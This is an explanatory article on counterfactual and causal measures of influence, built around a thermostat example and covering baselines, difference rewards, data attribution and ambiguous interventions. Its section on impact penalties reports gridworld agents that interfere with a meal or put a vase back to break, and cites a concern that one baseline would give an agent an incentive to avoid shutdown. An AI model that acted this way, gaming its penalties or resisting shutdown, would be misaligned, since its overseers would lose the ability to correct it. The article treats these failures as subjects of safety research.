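# Counterfactual and causal measures of how much a system shapes outcomes

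## Comparing the world with and without a system

A thermostat keeps a room comfortable all winter. Measuring how much of that comfort is due to the thermostat means comparing the room as it was with the room as it would have been without the thermostat, and quantifying the difference. Counterfactual and causal measures of influence are formal versions of this comparison. Geneticists make it when they ask what a gene contributes to a trait, neuroscientists when they ask what a brain region contributes to a skill, and voting researchers when they ask how much one committee member affects the committee's decisions. The room without the thermostat never existed ("counterfactual" means contrary to fact), so someone has to work out what would have happened in it, and doing that by rule requires a causal model.

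### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable the model explains, that give the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background conditions the model leaves unexplained. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, writes each equation as $v_i = f_i(v, u)$, where $v$ stands for the variables inside the model and $u$ for the background conditions. The values of the background conditions determine the values of all the other variables, so a probability distribution over the background conditions determines a distribution over the rest.

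The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. Meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. The graph shows which variables depend on which, while the equations also specify how.

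An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the equations, a constant replaces the variable's own equation. If the knob is on high and the meat is coming out well done, forcing the flame to low makes the meat come out rare. The knob stays on high, because changing the flame changes only the things the flame affects. The notation for forcing $X$ to the value $x$ is $do(X=x)$.

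Forcing a value and observing it can give very different answers. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman has a potassium deficiency one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. Yet the chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she doesn't, because she is more likely to eat one when she is deficient. If she were forced to eat a banana, or forced not to, regardless of her potassium level, the chance would be 26% either way. In symbols, $P(Y \mid X=x)$ and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ differ when something else influences both $X$ and $Y$.

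### The thermostat as a model

The thermostat example has three variables. The weather is cold ($Z=1$) with probability 0.9 and mild ($Z=0$) otherwise. The thermostat is the rule $X=Z$, which turns the heater on ($X=1$) when it is cold and off ($X=0$) when it is mild. The room is comfortable ($Y=1$) exactly when $X=Z$, because a cold day without heating leaves it too cold and a mild day with heating leaves it too hot. The graph has arrows from weather to heater, from weather to comfort and from heater to comfort.

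Later sections also use two variants. In one, the weather is cold half the time. The other adds a second heater, which can warm the room without the first.

The rule $X=Z$ is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short. Real thermostats sense the temperature of the room, not the weather, and for good reason. As Kennaway (2015) points out in *When causation does not imply correlation*, a controller that sensed a disturbance and calculated the right response would not oppose any disturbance it failed to sense. For example, a thermostat that sensed only the weather would not correct for an open window.

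Suppose an investigator has only a log of the heater and the comfort over a thousand days. The heater column switches between 0 and 1, while the comfort column is always 1. Because comfort never varies, its covariance with the heater is zero. (The correlation coefficient is undefined, since its formula divides by the spread of $Y$, which is also zero.) The investigator would find no sign that the heater affects the room, because the thermostat works perfectly.

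Kennaway found the same effect in a simulated feedback controller working against a randomly drifting disturbance, so it isn't just an artefact of a toy model. The controlled quantity was the sum of the controller's output and the disturbance. Although both directly affected it, its correlation was only 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 in these runs as indistinguishable from zero. The output and disturbance had no direct causal link, yet their correlation was −0.999. Longer runs and different settings don't remove the problem. Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume a condition called Faithfulness, roughly "no causation without correlation", which control systems routinely violate.

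Experiments are a better way to find out how much a heating system affects the temperature. Kennaway notes that if a disturbance that should change the temperature barely does, one should suspect that a controller is counteracting it. Another experiment is to disable the heater and count how many days stay comfortable.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

How likely is a comfortable room with the heater off? The model yields three different numbers, depending on what one means.

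In the log, the heater was off only on mild days, and all of those were comfortable, so $P(Y=1 \mid X=0) = 1$. If somebody disables the heater regardless of the weather, only the mild days are comfortable, and $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)) = 0.1$. Last Tuesday, the heater was on and the room was comfortable. The probability that it would have been comfortable with the heater off is 0, because the heater was on only if Tuesday was cold, and a cold day without heating is uncomfortable.

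The reasoning about Tuesday follows a procedure that Pearl breaks into three steps. Abduction uses what actually happened to update beliefs about the background conditions (the heater was on, so $Z=1$). Action replaces the equation for the cause with the hypothetical value ($X=0$ in place of $X=Z$). Prediction then solves the altered equations under the updated background conditions ($X \neq Z$, so $Y=0$). *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the other two kinds of question use the same procedure with a step missing. Omitting action leaves a question that can be answered by reading the log, while omitting abduction leaves an ordinary prediction about an intervention, on a day about which nothing in particular is known.

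One also has to take the evidence about Tuesday into account before altering anything, because it comes from the actual day, when nobody interfered with the heater. Observing an uncomfortable room after disabling the heater would be evidence about a different situation.

The question can also be read another way: if the heater had been off on Tuesday, it would have been because the day was mild, and the room would have been fine. This reading, which philosophers call backtracking, keeps the thermostat's rule and revises the weather. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the standard procedure as keeping the background conditions the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds and changing the causal laws. Backtracking would give the thermostat no measured influence, because the room is comfortable whether the heater is on or off. To see the heater's effect, one must hold the cold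 weather fixed and break the link between the weather and the heater.

The result is about as trustworthy as the equations. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the three steps define what a counterfactual is within a structural causal model, and that the answers depend strongly on the model's details, including how the noise enters. In practice, abduction is usually the hardest step. In the thermostat example, it only required looking at the heater. In a larger model, it means working backwards through the equations from observed outcomes to the noise that produced them. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes this as the most computationally demanding of the three steps, because noise variables that were independent beforehand generally become dependent given the evidence.

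### Distributions, entropy and information

*Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) gives a practical reason to measure causal strength, even though a causal model with all its probabilities is already enough to answer every question about interventions. Anyone who draws a causal graph has to decide how much detail to include, and that requires some way to tell weak arrows from strong ones. Many measures of causal strength, including the one in that paper, compare whole probability distributions, and they use three quantities from information theory.

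A probability distribution over outcomes gives the probability of each possible outcome. With the thermostat working, the distribution is 1 for comfortable and 0 for uncomfortable. With the heater stuck off, it is 0.1 for comfortable and 0.9 for uncomfortable.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, summed over the outcomes. For the weather,

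$$H(Z) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

If the weather is cold half the time, its entropy is one bit. With a working thermostat, the entropy of comfort is zero because the outcome is certain.

Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$. Its formula is $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum p \log_2 (p/q)$. Taking $P$ as comfort with the thermostat and $Q$ as comfort with the heater stuck off,

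$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = 1 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 3.32 \text{ bits.}$$

One can think of this as the average extra surprise per day for someone who expects the unheated room but observes the heated one. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ makes it infinite, because uncomfortable days occur in the unheated room and someone who expects the working thermostat gives them zero probability.

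Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives, on average, about another. It equals the entropy of one variable minus whatever entropy remains once the other is known, so $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$. The heater's state reveals the weather completely:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X) \approx 0.47 - 0 = 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

The same subtraction for heater and comfort gives $0 - 0 = 0$. Mutual information detects many relationships that correlation misses, such as curved ones, but both fail here because comfort doesn't vary. Janzing and colleagues accept mutual information as the strength of an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ when the graph contains only that arrow, since all the dependence between $X$ and $Y$ must then come from it. In the thermostat's graph, the weather affects both the heater and comfort, and the heater's effect can be detected only by breaking the match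 between the heater and the weather.

### What a measure has to settle first

The figure of 3.32 bits is the answer to one version of the opening question, and defining that version required several decisions.

An analyst has to choose what counts as the system. It could be the heater or the rule that operates it, since a household can lose the rule and still run the heater by hand or at random. The analyst also has to choose the baseline, which is what replaces the system in the comparison world, because the equations don't determine it. If the baseline is a heater stuck off, one day in ten is comfortable and the relative entropy is 3.32 bits. If it is a heater stuck on, nine days in ten are comfortable and the relative entropy is only $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.15$ bits. If the weather is cold half the time, either baseline gives exactly 1 bit.

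The measured influence also depends on which outcome is chosen. Any log would show the heater's effect on the fuel bill, but not its effect on comfort. The period matters as well. An hour after the heater fails, the walls may still hold enough warmth that nobody notices, but by the next morning the room is freezing. (The three-variable model leaves out time and treats each day separately.) Finally, the result depends on the measure used. The thermostat's influence can be reported as a 0.9 increase in the probability of comfort or as a 3.32-bit shift in the distribution, and the two measures may rank a set of systems differently. A figure for a system's influence means little unless its author states all of these choices.

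### How much it matters, and whether it did it

We can ask how much a heater matters to a room in general, or whether it made the room comfortable last Tuesday. The first question is about what philosophers call type causation, and the second is about token causation. In statistics, *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) contrasts the effects of causes with the causes of effects, and illustrates the distinction with a court case. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual cases. On the general question, the court ruled against them for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg but was willing to consider 80 mg. In the two test cases, it held that they could not establish that the drug was responsible.

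Even perfect statistics about how an exposure affects a group don't settle whether it made the difference for one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Ted, who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, 11% of those exposed get lung cancer, compared with 6% of those not exposed. Perhaps 6% get the disease whether or not they are exposed and another 5% get it only if exposed, in which case the probability that asbestos made the difference for Ted is 5/11, or about 0.45. Or perhaps 11% get it only if exposed and a different 6% get it only if *not* exposed. This seems biologically odd, but it fits the same figures, and it would mean that asbestos certainly made the difference for Ted. The data alone therefore place the probability somewhere between 0.45 and 1. American civil law requires a claim to be more probable than not, and the data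 can't establish whether Ted's claim meets that standard because the range includes values on both sides of 0.5.

The thermostat's equations are known, so each case has an exact answer. On a cold day, comfort depended on the heater being on. On a mild day, the heater was off anyway, so removing it would have changed nothing. Nine days in ten are cold, which matches the thermostat's 0.9 increase in the probability of comfort compared with a heater stuck off.

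That agreement is fragile. The verdict on each day used the test that the effect would not have occurred if the cause had not. This is the basic idea of the theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, last revised 2024), which reports that decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple version of it. Backup causes are one reason. If the second heater is in the room, ready to start if the first one fails, Tuesday's comfort no longer depends on the first heater, even though the first heater did all the warming. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) observes that every existing mathematical framework defines general causation precisely, but that there is still no universal definition of causation in a single case.

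## What the system is compared with: choosing the baseline

Choosing a baseline means choosing a null intervention, the change to the system that produces the comparison world. A heater stuck off and a heater stuck on are two possible replacements, the extremes among those that ignore the weather.

### The thermostat under different baselines

With the thermostat working, every day is comfortable. Suppose something else runs the heater and turns it on with probability $q$, whatever the weather. Since nine days in ten are cold, the chance of a comfortable day is then

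$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

| What happens to the heater | $q$ | Chance of comfort | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It stays off | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| It follows a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It switches at random with its usual frequency | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| It stays on | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Using a switched-off heater as the baseline shows what the household would lose if the heating broke down, which is probably what most people mean when they ask what a heater does for a room.

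Leaving it on gives the most comfort of any rule that does not depend on the weather, since $0.1 + 0.8q$ is largest when $q = 1$. The thermostat gains the remaining 0.1 by responding to the weather.

The fair coin treats both settings alike, which is useful when neither is obviously the "off" setting. However, the result depends on how many settings the heater has. If the heater also had a boost setting that always made the room too hot, a random choice among the three settings would give a comfortable room only a third of the time. The thermostat's measured influence would then rise from 0.5 to 0.67, even though it never uses the boost setting.

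Switching the heater on at random, at its usual frequency, keeps it on for the same share of days but no longer matches it to the weather, so the loss of 0.18 is due to timing alone. If cold days have probability $p$, this loss is $2p(1-p)$. In a place where every day is cold, the heater is always on, and random switching at that frequency leaves it always on. The loss is therefore zero, even though the house would freeze without the heater.

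These baselines change how the heater behaves and leave the rest of history alone. Imagining that the thermostat never existed means going further back. The household might have bought a wood stove instead, or insulated the walls, or moved. The chance of comfort is 0.1 only if they would have lived without any heating at all. (Whether anyone can delete a system from history without changing everything else is a difficulty of its own.)

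An analyst can also switch the heater off for a single day and let the thermostat control it on all the others. In the three-variable model, the chance of comfort on that day is again 0.1, because the days don't affect each other. In a real house the two comparisons give different results, because a month without heating can burst the pipes, which is much worse than the nuisance of one day without it.

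It makes sense for someone deciding whether to buy a thermostat to compare it with whatever they would use otherwise. If an occupant switching the heating by hand gets the temperature right on 95 days in 100, a thermostat that gets it right every day raises that proportion by only 0.05.

Finally, one can compare each day with the day somebody installed the thermostat. If that day was cold and the room unheated, every comfortable day since then counts as a change, including mild days when the heater never came on. If that day was mild and the room already comfortable, later comfortable days count as no change. Under this baseline, every change since installation counts as the thermostat's effect, including changes due to the weather.

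### Clamping one agent in a group

Engineers who design groups of learning agents need a measure of each agent's contribution, because they want to reward the agents for it. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, put an agent on each router of a simulated data network and tried to minimise the total cost of the traffic. Their reward for each agent is the result of the whole group minus the result with that agent's part clamped, meaning set to a fixed value:

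$$\text{WLU} = G(z) - G(z \text{ with the agent clamped}).$$

Here $z$ is everything the agents did and $G$ is the score for the group's performance. Rewards of this form are called difference rewards. Wolpert and Tumer call theirs the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him.

One of their examples has two routers, each with one packet to send. A shared link costs $x^3$ when $x$ packets use it. Each router also has a private link, which costs 2 for one packet. If both routers use the shared link, the cost is 8, compared with 4 if both use their private links. Suppose router B uses the shared link, and consider how much router A adds to the total cost. The answer depends on the clamp:

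| Router A clamped to | Total cost with A clamped | Added by A on the shared link | Added by A on its private link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending nothing | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Its private link | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| The shared link | 8 | 0 | −5 |

Router A's contribution when it uses the shared link is 7, 5 or 0, depending on the clamping value. But in every row, moving to the private link improves A's figure by 5, the same amount the move saves the network. In general, any change in an agent's behaviour alters its reward and the group's result by the same amount, because the clamped term doesn't depend on what the agent actually did. Difference rewards therefore give an agent the right incentives whatever the clamping value, but they don't determine a unique figure for how much the agent contributed.

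Rewarding every agent with the group's result would also align their incentives, but in a large network that result depends on hundreds of other routers, so an agent can hardly detect the effect of its own choices. The subtraction in a difference reward removes much of that noise. In the experiments, the routing cost per packet was up to 32% higher under a standard method, in which each router picks the lowest-cost path for its own packets, than under the algorithm with difference rewards.

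Wolpert and Tumer call clamping a purely "fictional" operation. They clamp the agent's action and everything it would have affected, leave the rest of history unchanged, and don't try to predict what would really have happened. They count this as a strength because it requires no model of how the network would have evolved. It is also a limitation for measuring influence, because accounting for how others would have responded can reverse the answer.

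A baseline has to specify whether everyone else adapts, as an example of Braess' paradox shows, in which a new road makes traffic worse. Six drivers travel between two towns that have two highways and a connecting road between them. Once no driver can gain by switching routes, each trip takes 92 units of time. Without the connecting road, each would take 83, so closing it to everyone would save each driver 9 units. But if the road closed to only one of the drivers who use it, and the other five kept to their routes, that driver's trip would take 93. The road therefore harms its users when the baseline lets everyone adapt, but helps them when it holds the other drivers' routes fixed.

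### Averages as baselines

The clamping value affects how quickly agents learn, even if it doesn't affect their incentives. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer tested three values on a problem in which each of 60 agents chooses which nights of the week to go to a bar, and a night is enjoyable only if neither too few nor too many turn up. Depending on the value, the agent in the comparison world stayed home all week, attended every night, or made the average fraction of a visit each night (a seventh, for an agent who goes once a week).

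The average worked well as a baseline however many nights the agents had to attend. A baseline of staying home did slightly worse as the number of nights rose. A baseline of attending every night did badly when agents went out only once or twice a week, but caught up when they went out six times, when it was almost the same as the average. If the baseline is far from an agent's normal behaviour, the reward also reflects crowding on nights the agent did not affect.

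Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, use a slightly different average. They hold the other agents fixed, work out the group's result for each action the agent could have taken, and subtract the mean of those results from the actual result to get what they call the "aristocrat utility". In their test, agents had to choose a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancelled out. With 100 devices, agents learning from this reward did best, while agents rewarded with the group's result struggled. With 1,000 devices, a simple search left errors up to twenty times as large as those left by agents using the aristocrat utility.

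For the thermostat, the same calculation weights each heater setting by how often it is used. On a cold day, a heater that is on 90% of the time would probably have been on anyway, so the expected comfort is 0.9 and the thermostat's contribution is 0.1. On a mild day, the expected comfort is 0.1 and the contribution is 0.9. The average over all days is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, matching the table. Oddly, the thermostat gets more credit for each mild day, when the heater stays off, than for each cold day. Compared with a heater stuck off, it would get full credit for cold days and none for mild ones.

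Averages can also serve as a baseline for a process that has no separate agents in it. Some processes tend towards a particular result from almost any start, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. To find out whether one run did anything special, an analyst can subtract the average improvement over many starting points. Let $\Omega(x)$ score how good state $x$ is, let $f^t(x)$ be the state that $x$ turns into after time $t$, and let $X$ be a set of starting points. The adjusted score is

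$$\Omega_{\text{cf}}(x,t) = \big[\Omega(f^t(x)) - \Omega(x)\big] - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x' \in X}\big[\Omega(f^t(x')) - \Omega(x')\big].$$

The first bracket is the improvement in this run, and the sum is the average improvement. A marble that rolls to the bottom from a typical height scores about zero.

For a thermostat, the result depends heavily on what $X$ contains. Suppose a comfortable room counts as 1, an uncomfortable one counts as 0, and every run starts with an uncomfortable room. If the thermostat works in every run, each room improves by 1 and the average improvement is also 1, so subtracting the average gives the thermostat a score of 0. If it is broken in half of the runs and those rooms stay uncomfortable, the average improvement is 0.5, and a run with a working thermostat scores 0.5. The set of starting points has to include cases without the system, or subtracting the average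 will remove the influence being measured.

### Doing nothing, and when

A measure of influence can also serve as a penalty. A robot told to cross a room might break a vase on the way, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. A designer can instead penalise the robot for changing the world in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

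$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

They compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline, which a later revision of the paper credits to Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Doing nothing means taking a special action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step.

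The tests used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. It should leave the dish alone. In the Vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put.

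Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with several measures of deviation. Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Attainable utility is the average change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. A cruder measure, unreachability, captures only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
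| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Takes the dish, with relative reachability or attainable utility | Behaves well |
| Inaction | Behaves well | Puts the vase back, under five of eight versions of the penalty |
| Stepwise inaction | Behaves well | Behaves well |

The failure in the Sushi environment is called interference. Eating the dish changes the environment from its starting state, so the agent prevents the meal to avoid the penalty. With the starting-state baseline, both of the finer measures scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the bad one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty made things worse. Unreachability avoided the problem only because the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on behaviour.

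In the Vase environment, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, a failure called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so leaving it intact deviates from the inaction baseline, and the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. The versions that clearly avoided offsetting penalised only irreversible losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised once for each action, when it acts, so it gains nothing by reversing the action afterwards.

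Some failures come from the measure rather than the baseline. In another environment, where the agent has to push a box without trapping it in a corner, the unreachability measure failed with all three baselines. After any push, the agent can't return the world to exactly how it was, so this measure penalizes moving the box safely as much as trapping it.

The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact at that moment, so a direct comparison finds little wrong. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, so the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate the world where the agent acted and the world where it did nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both, and compare the two futures. The vase breaks only in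 the future where the agent put it on the belt. Their experiments used a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction, and nobody has such a simulator for the real world.

They also raise an objection to the whole approach, which is that doing nothing isn't always harmless. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment causes a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no additional damage compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they admit that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

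Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), later argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that even with simulated futures, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo a delayed effect it has already set in motion. An agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop has no incentive to close it, because the door would now stay open by default. A more serious case is a car that has accelerated towards a red light with a pedestrian in the road. Hitting the pedestrian is now the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to brake.

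The older inaction baseline does better here, because if the agent had done nothing all along, the door would be closed and the pedestrian would be safe. The agent should offset the effects of its actions in these cases but not in the case of the vase, because rescuing the vase was the task. Vika therefore suggests changing the reward so that the agent earns it only while the task remains done. The agent would then lose its reward if it put the vase back, and the inaction baseline would be safe to use. If that isn't feasible and rewards are rare, the designer can restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. These proposals seem sensible, but only a handful of toy examples support them.

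In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner considered comparing each action's result with the world as it is now instead. He was drawn to this idea, but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is currently running, so letting someone turn it off would count as a large change.

### Harm and the default action

Definitions of harm also need a baseline. On one counterfactual account, an action harms people to the extent that it leaves them worse off than a default action would have. Cases where it leaves them better off don't cancel the harm.

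Suppose nine days in ten are cold, and a landlord installs a heater that switches on at random nine days in ten. If the default is no heating, the tenant is better off on the 81% of days that are cold and heated, and worse off on the 9% that are mild and heated. If the default is a working thermostat, the same heater leaves the tenant worse off on 18% of days and never better off. Choosing the default means deciding what the landlord owed the tenant, which can't be determined from the causal model.

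Harm in this sense is also difficult to infer from behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, represent an AI system's beliefs as a causal model that guides its decisions. They report a proof that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone how harmful the system believes its decisions to be, because two internal models can both fit everything the observer has seen and still give different predictions for situations that haven't occurred.

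### Comparing one change with another

The choice of comparison has also caused problems in machine learning research, where researchers can often run the counterfactual on a computer. Data attribution methods, for instance, try to measure how much each training example influenced a model's behaviour. They often rank the same examples differently, and researchers have commonly blamed approximation error, since retraining a large model without each example in turn takes too much computation and the methods have to estimate the effect instead.

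Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many of these methods measure different things. An influence score depends on which behaviour is measured, how the training example is changed, and how the model then responds. To separate these differences from approximation error, they used a simple classifier for pictures of clothing, which has a single best solution and allows very accurate calculation. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings even when both counterfactual models were computed exactly, so better approximations can't resolve the disagreement. Moving the model one training step produced a ranking almost unrelated to the one from estimating where training would settle after a tiny change in an example's weight. Two of their behaviour measures, however, always gave the same ranking, because one always increases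 with the other.

Another example comes from tests of bias in language models, in which a researcher changes a patient's gender in a medical question and checks whether the model's answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that one model changed its answer in 14.9% of 919 cases. When they reworded a sentence in each question but left the gender unchanged, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the gender swap is no evidence that the model is sensitive to gender in particular.

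The usual baseline in such tests is the original text. Yang and colleagues propose instead comparing the edited text with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. Like a placebo, the paraphrase includes the disturbance of editing but not the change of interest. Matching the amount of editing matters because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text went from 5% to 60%.

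Yang and colleagues applied this to MedPerturb, a set of medical cases that earlier researchers had used to argue that models respond to gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five statistical measures. Only 5 stayed significant against the matched paraphrase, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model. They also tried a weaker baseline, the variation from running the same prompt repeatedly. The effect of the edit exceeded that variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when the baseline was the matched paraphrase.

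Effects can still be detected against the paraphrase baseline. Swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male changed the smaller model's answer 87% of the time, far above the baseline. The method also detected a small gender bias in a larger set of professional biographies, where changing the text to describe a woman made the models lean slightly more towards "nurse" than "professor". The medical result is weaker evidence that no effect exists, because the set has only 100 cases and some paraphrases may have altered the medical meaning, which would raise the baseline.

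### Is one baseline the right one?

People who think one baseline is privileged usually favour inaction. They argue that influence is what the system caused, and that the world without its actions shows what would have happened anyway. When a commenter asked whether the baseline should take account of what ought to happen, Vika replied that its role is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, that death is not part of the agent's impact. On this view, comparing a thermostat with a person working the switch mixes the thermostat's influence with the person's.

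The weakness of this argument is that "inaction" can mean several things. Doing nothing from the start and doing nothing at the latest step gave opposite behaviour in the Vase environment, and doing nothing while driving a car would cause a crash. Inaction could be defined as whatever happens when the system loses power. That is precise enough for many machines, but some heating valves open when they lose power and others shut. The thermostat's influence would then be 0.1 or 0.9 depending on a spring in the valve, which has little to do with how well the thermostat controls the temperature.

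The alternative is to choose the baseline to suit the purpose. Yang and colleagues take this position, comparing the choice to that of a control condition in an experiment. A household needs the figure of 0.9 when deciding whether to repair a broken heater and 0.05 when deciding whether to replace a careful occupant with a thermostat, though neither figure is more real.

People can pick whichever baseline suits them. The manufacturer will advertise 0.9 and a rival will quote 0.05. Analysts can limit this problem by fixing the baseline before they see the results, as experimenters do with their control groups, and by checking whether a claim holds under other reasonable baselines. The examples above also suggest that a system's influence isn't a property of the system alone, so "how much did the thermostat contribute?" has no answer until somebody specifies a baseline. This doesn't make every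 claim about influence arbitrary. The thermostat provides more comfort than any rule that ignores the weather. But the claim that it accounts for most of the room's comfort does depend on the baseline, since it holds against a heater stuck off but not against one stuck on.

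## Systems that cannot be cleanly removed

The heater in the thermostat example is easy to remove because it has its own switch, which affects nothing else. Most systems have no such switch, which makes outcomes with and without them hard to compare for several reasons. "Without obesity" could mean many different changes to a person's life. A power cut that stops a heater also stops everything else on the circuit. If nobody had built railroads in America, somebody would probably have dug more canals. If the sun vanished, there would be no room whose comfort could be measured.

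### One name for several interventions

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use an invented example about cholesterol. Blood contains two kinds, HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Total cholesterol is a function of the two:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
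| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose researchers who don't know about HDL and LDL ask what would happen if they set everyone's total cholesterol to medium. The chance of heart disease would become 0.1 if they raised HDL and 0.8 if they raised LDL. In this population, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently, and the overall rate of heart disease is 0.48, so the same instruction can make people much healthier or much sicker. Records of untreated people don't show which result to expect, because 73% of those with medium cholesterol have high LDL and their rate of heart disease is 0.61, which matches neither intervention.

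A randomized trial of one drug would produce a single figure, and its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have produced a very different one.

The ambiguity also affects what software can infer from data. Spirtes and Scheines added two other diseases to the example, one caused by each kind of cholesterol, and considered twelve possible effects among the measured variables. An algorithm that assumes unambiguous interventions rules out six of them, including any effect of total cholesterol on the two added diseases. But a drug that lowers total cholesterol by lowering HDL would cut the chance of one of those diseases from 0.9 to 0.2. Once the algorithm allows for ambiguity, it can rule out only two of the twelve effects.

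The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so the chance of heart disease at a medium total is 0.3 whichever kind is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still no definite effect on the other two diseases.

Epidemiologists have had the same argument about obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman pointed out that exercise and liposuction could bring a person to the same body mass index (weight divided by height squared) but affect lifespan differently. Studies that only observe people's weight don't specify which intervention they are comparing, so Hernán and Taubman concluded that the effect of body mass index on mortality is ill defined. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* explains that, on this view, nobody can say obesity causes 100,000 deaths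 a year without naming a way of reducing it. The article objects that high blood pressure and inherited cancer genes would also stop counting as causes, and that epidemiologists could study only interventions.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that an effect can be well defined even if nobody can produce the cause by itself. In his notation, $do(\text{obesity}=x)$ stands for a minimal, imaginary change to the body that leaves diet and exercise as they were. He compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of the ride. Such effects are also useful for planning. Governments can ban cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people smoking, and the effect of an advertising ban varies between cultures. The effect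 of smoking on cancer is more stable, and anyone who knows it can assess many policies.

The tyre example works because the ride responds to the pressure, however the pressure came about. In the first cholesterol example, nothing responds to the total, so even the most delicate imaginary intervention on it has no unique effect. Pearl accepts that body mass index is only a rough proxy and that a proper description of obesity would list many bodily factors. That concession seems to settle much of the dispute. The effect is well defined if the list includes everything the body responds to, but writing that list is much like discovering HDL and LDL. Until someone has written it, Hernán and Taubman's objection to body mass index still holds.

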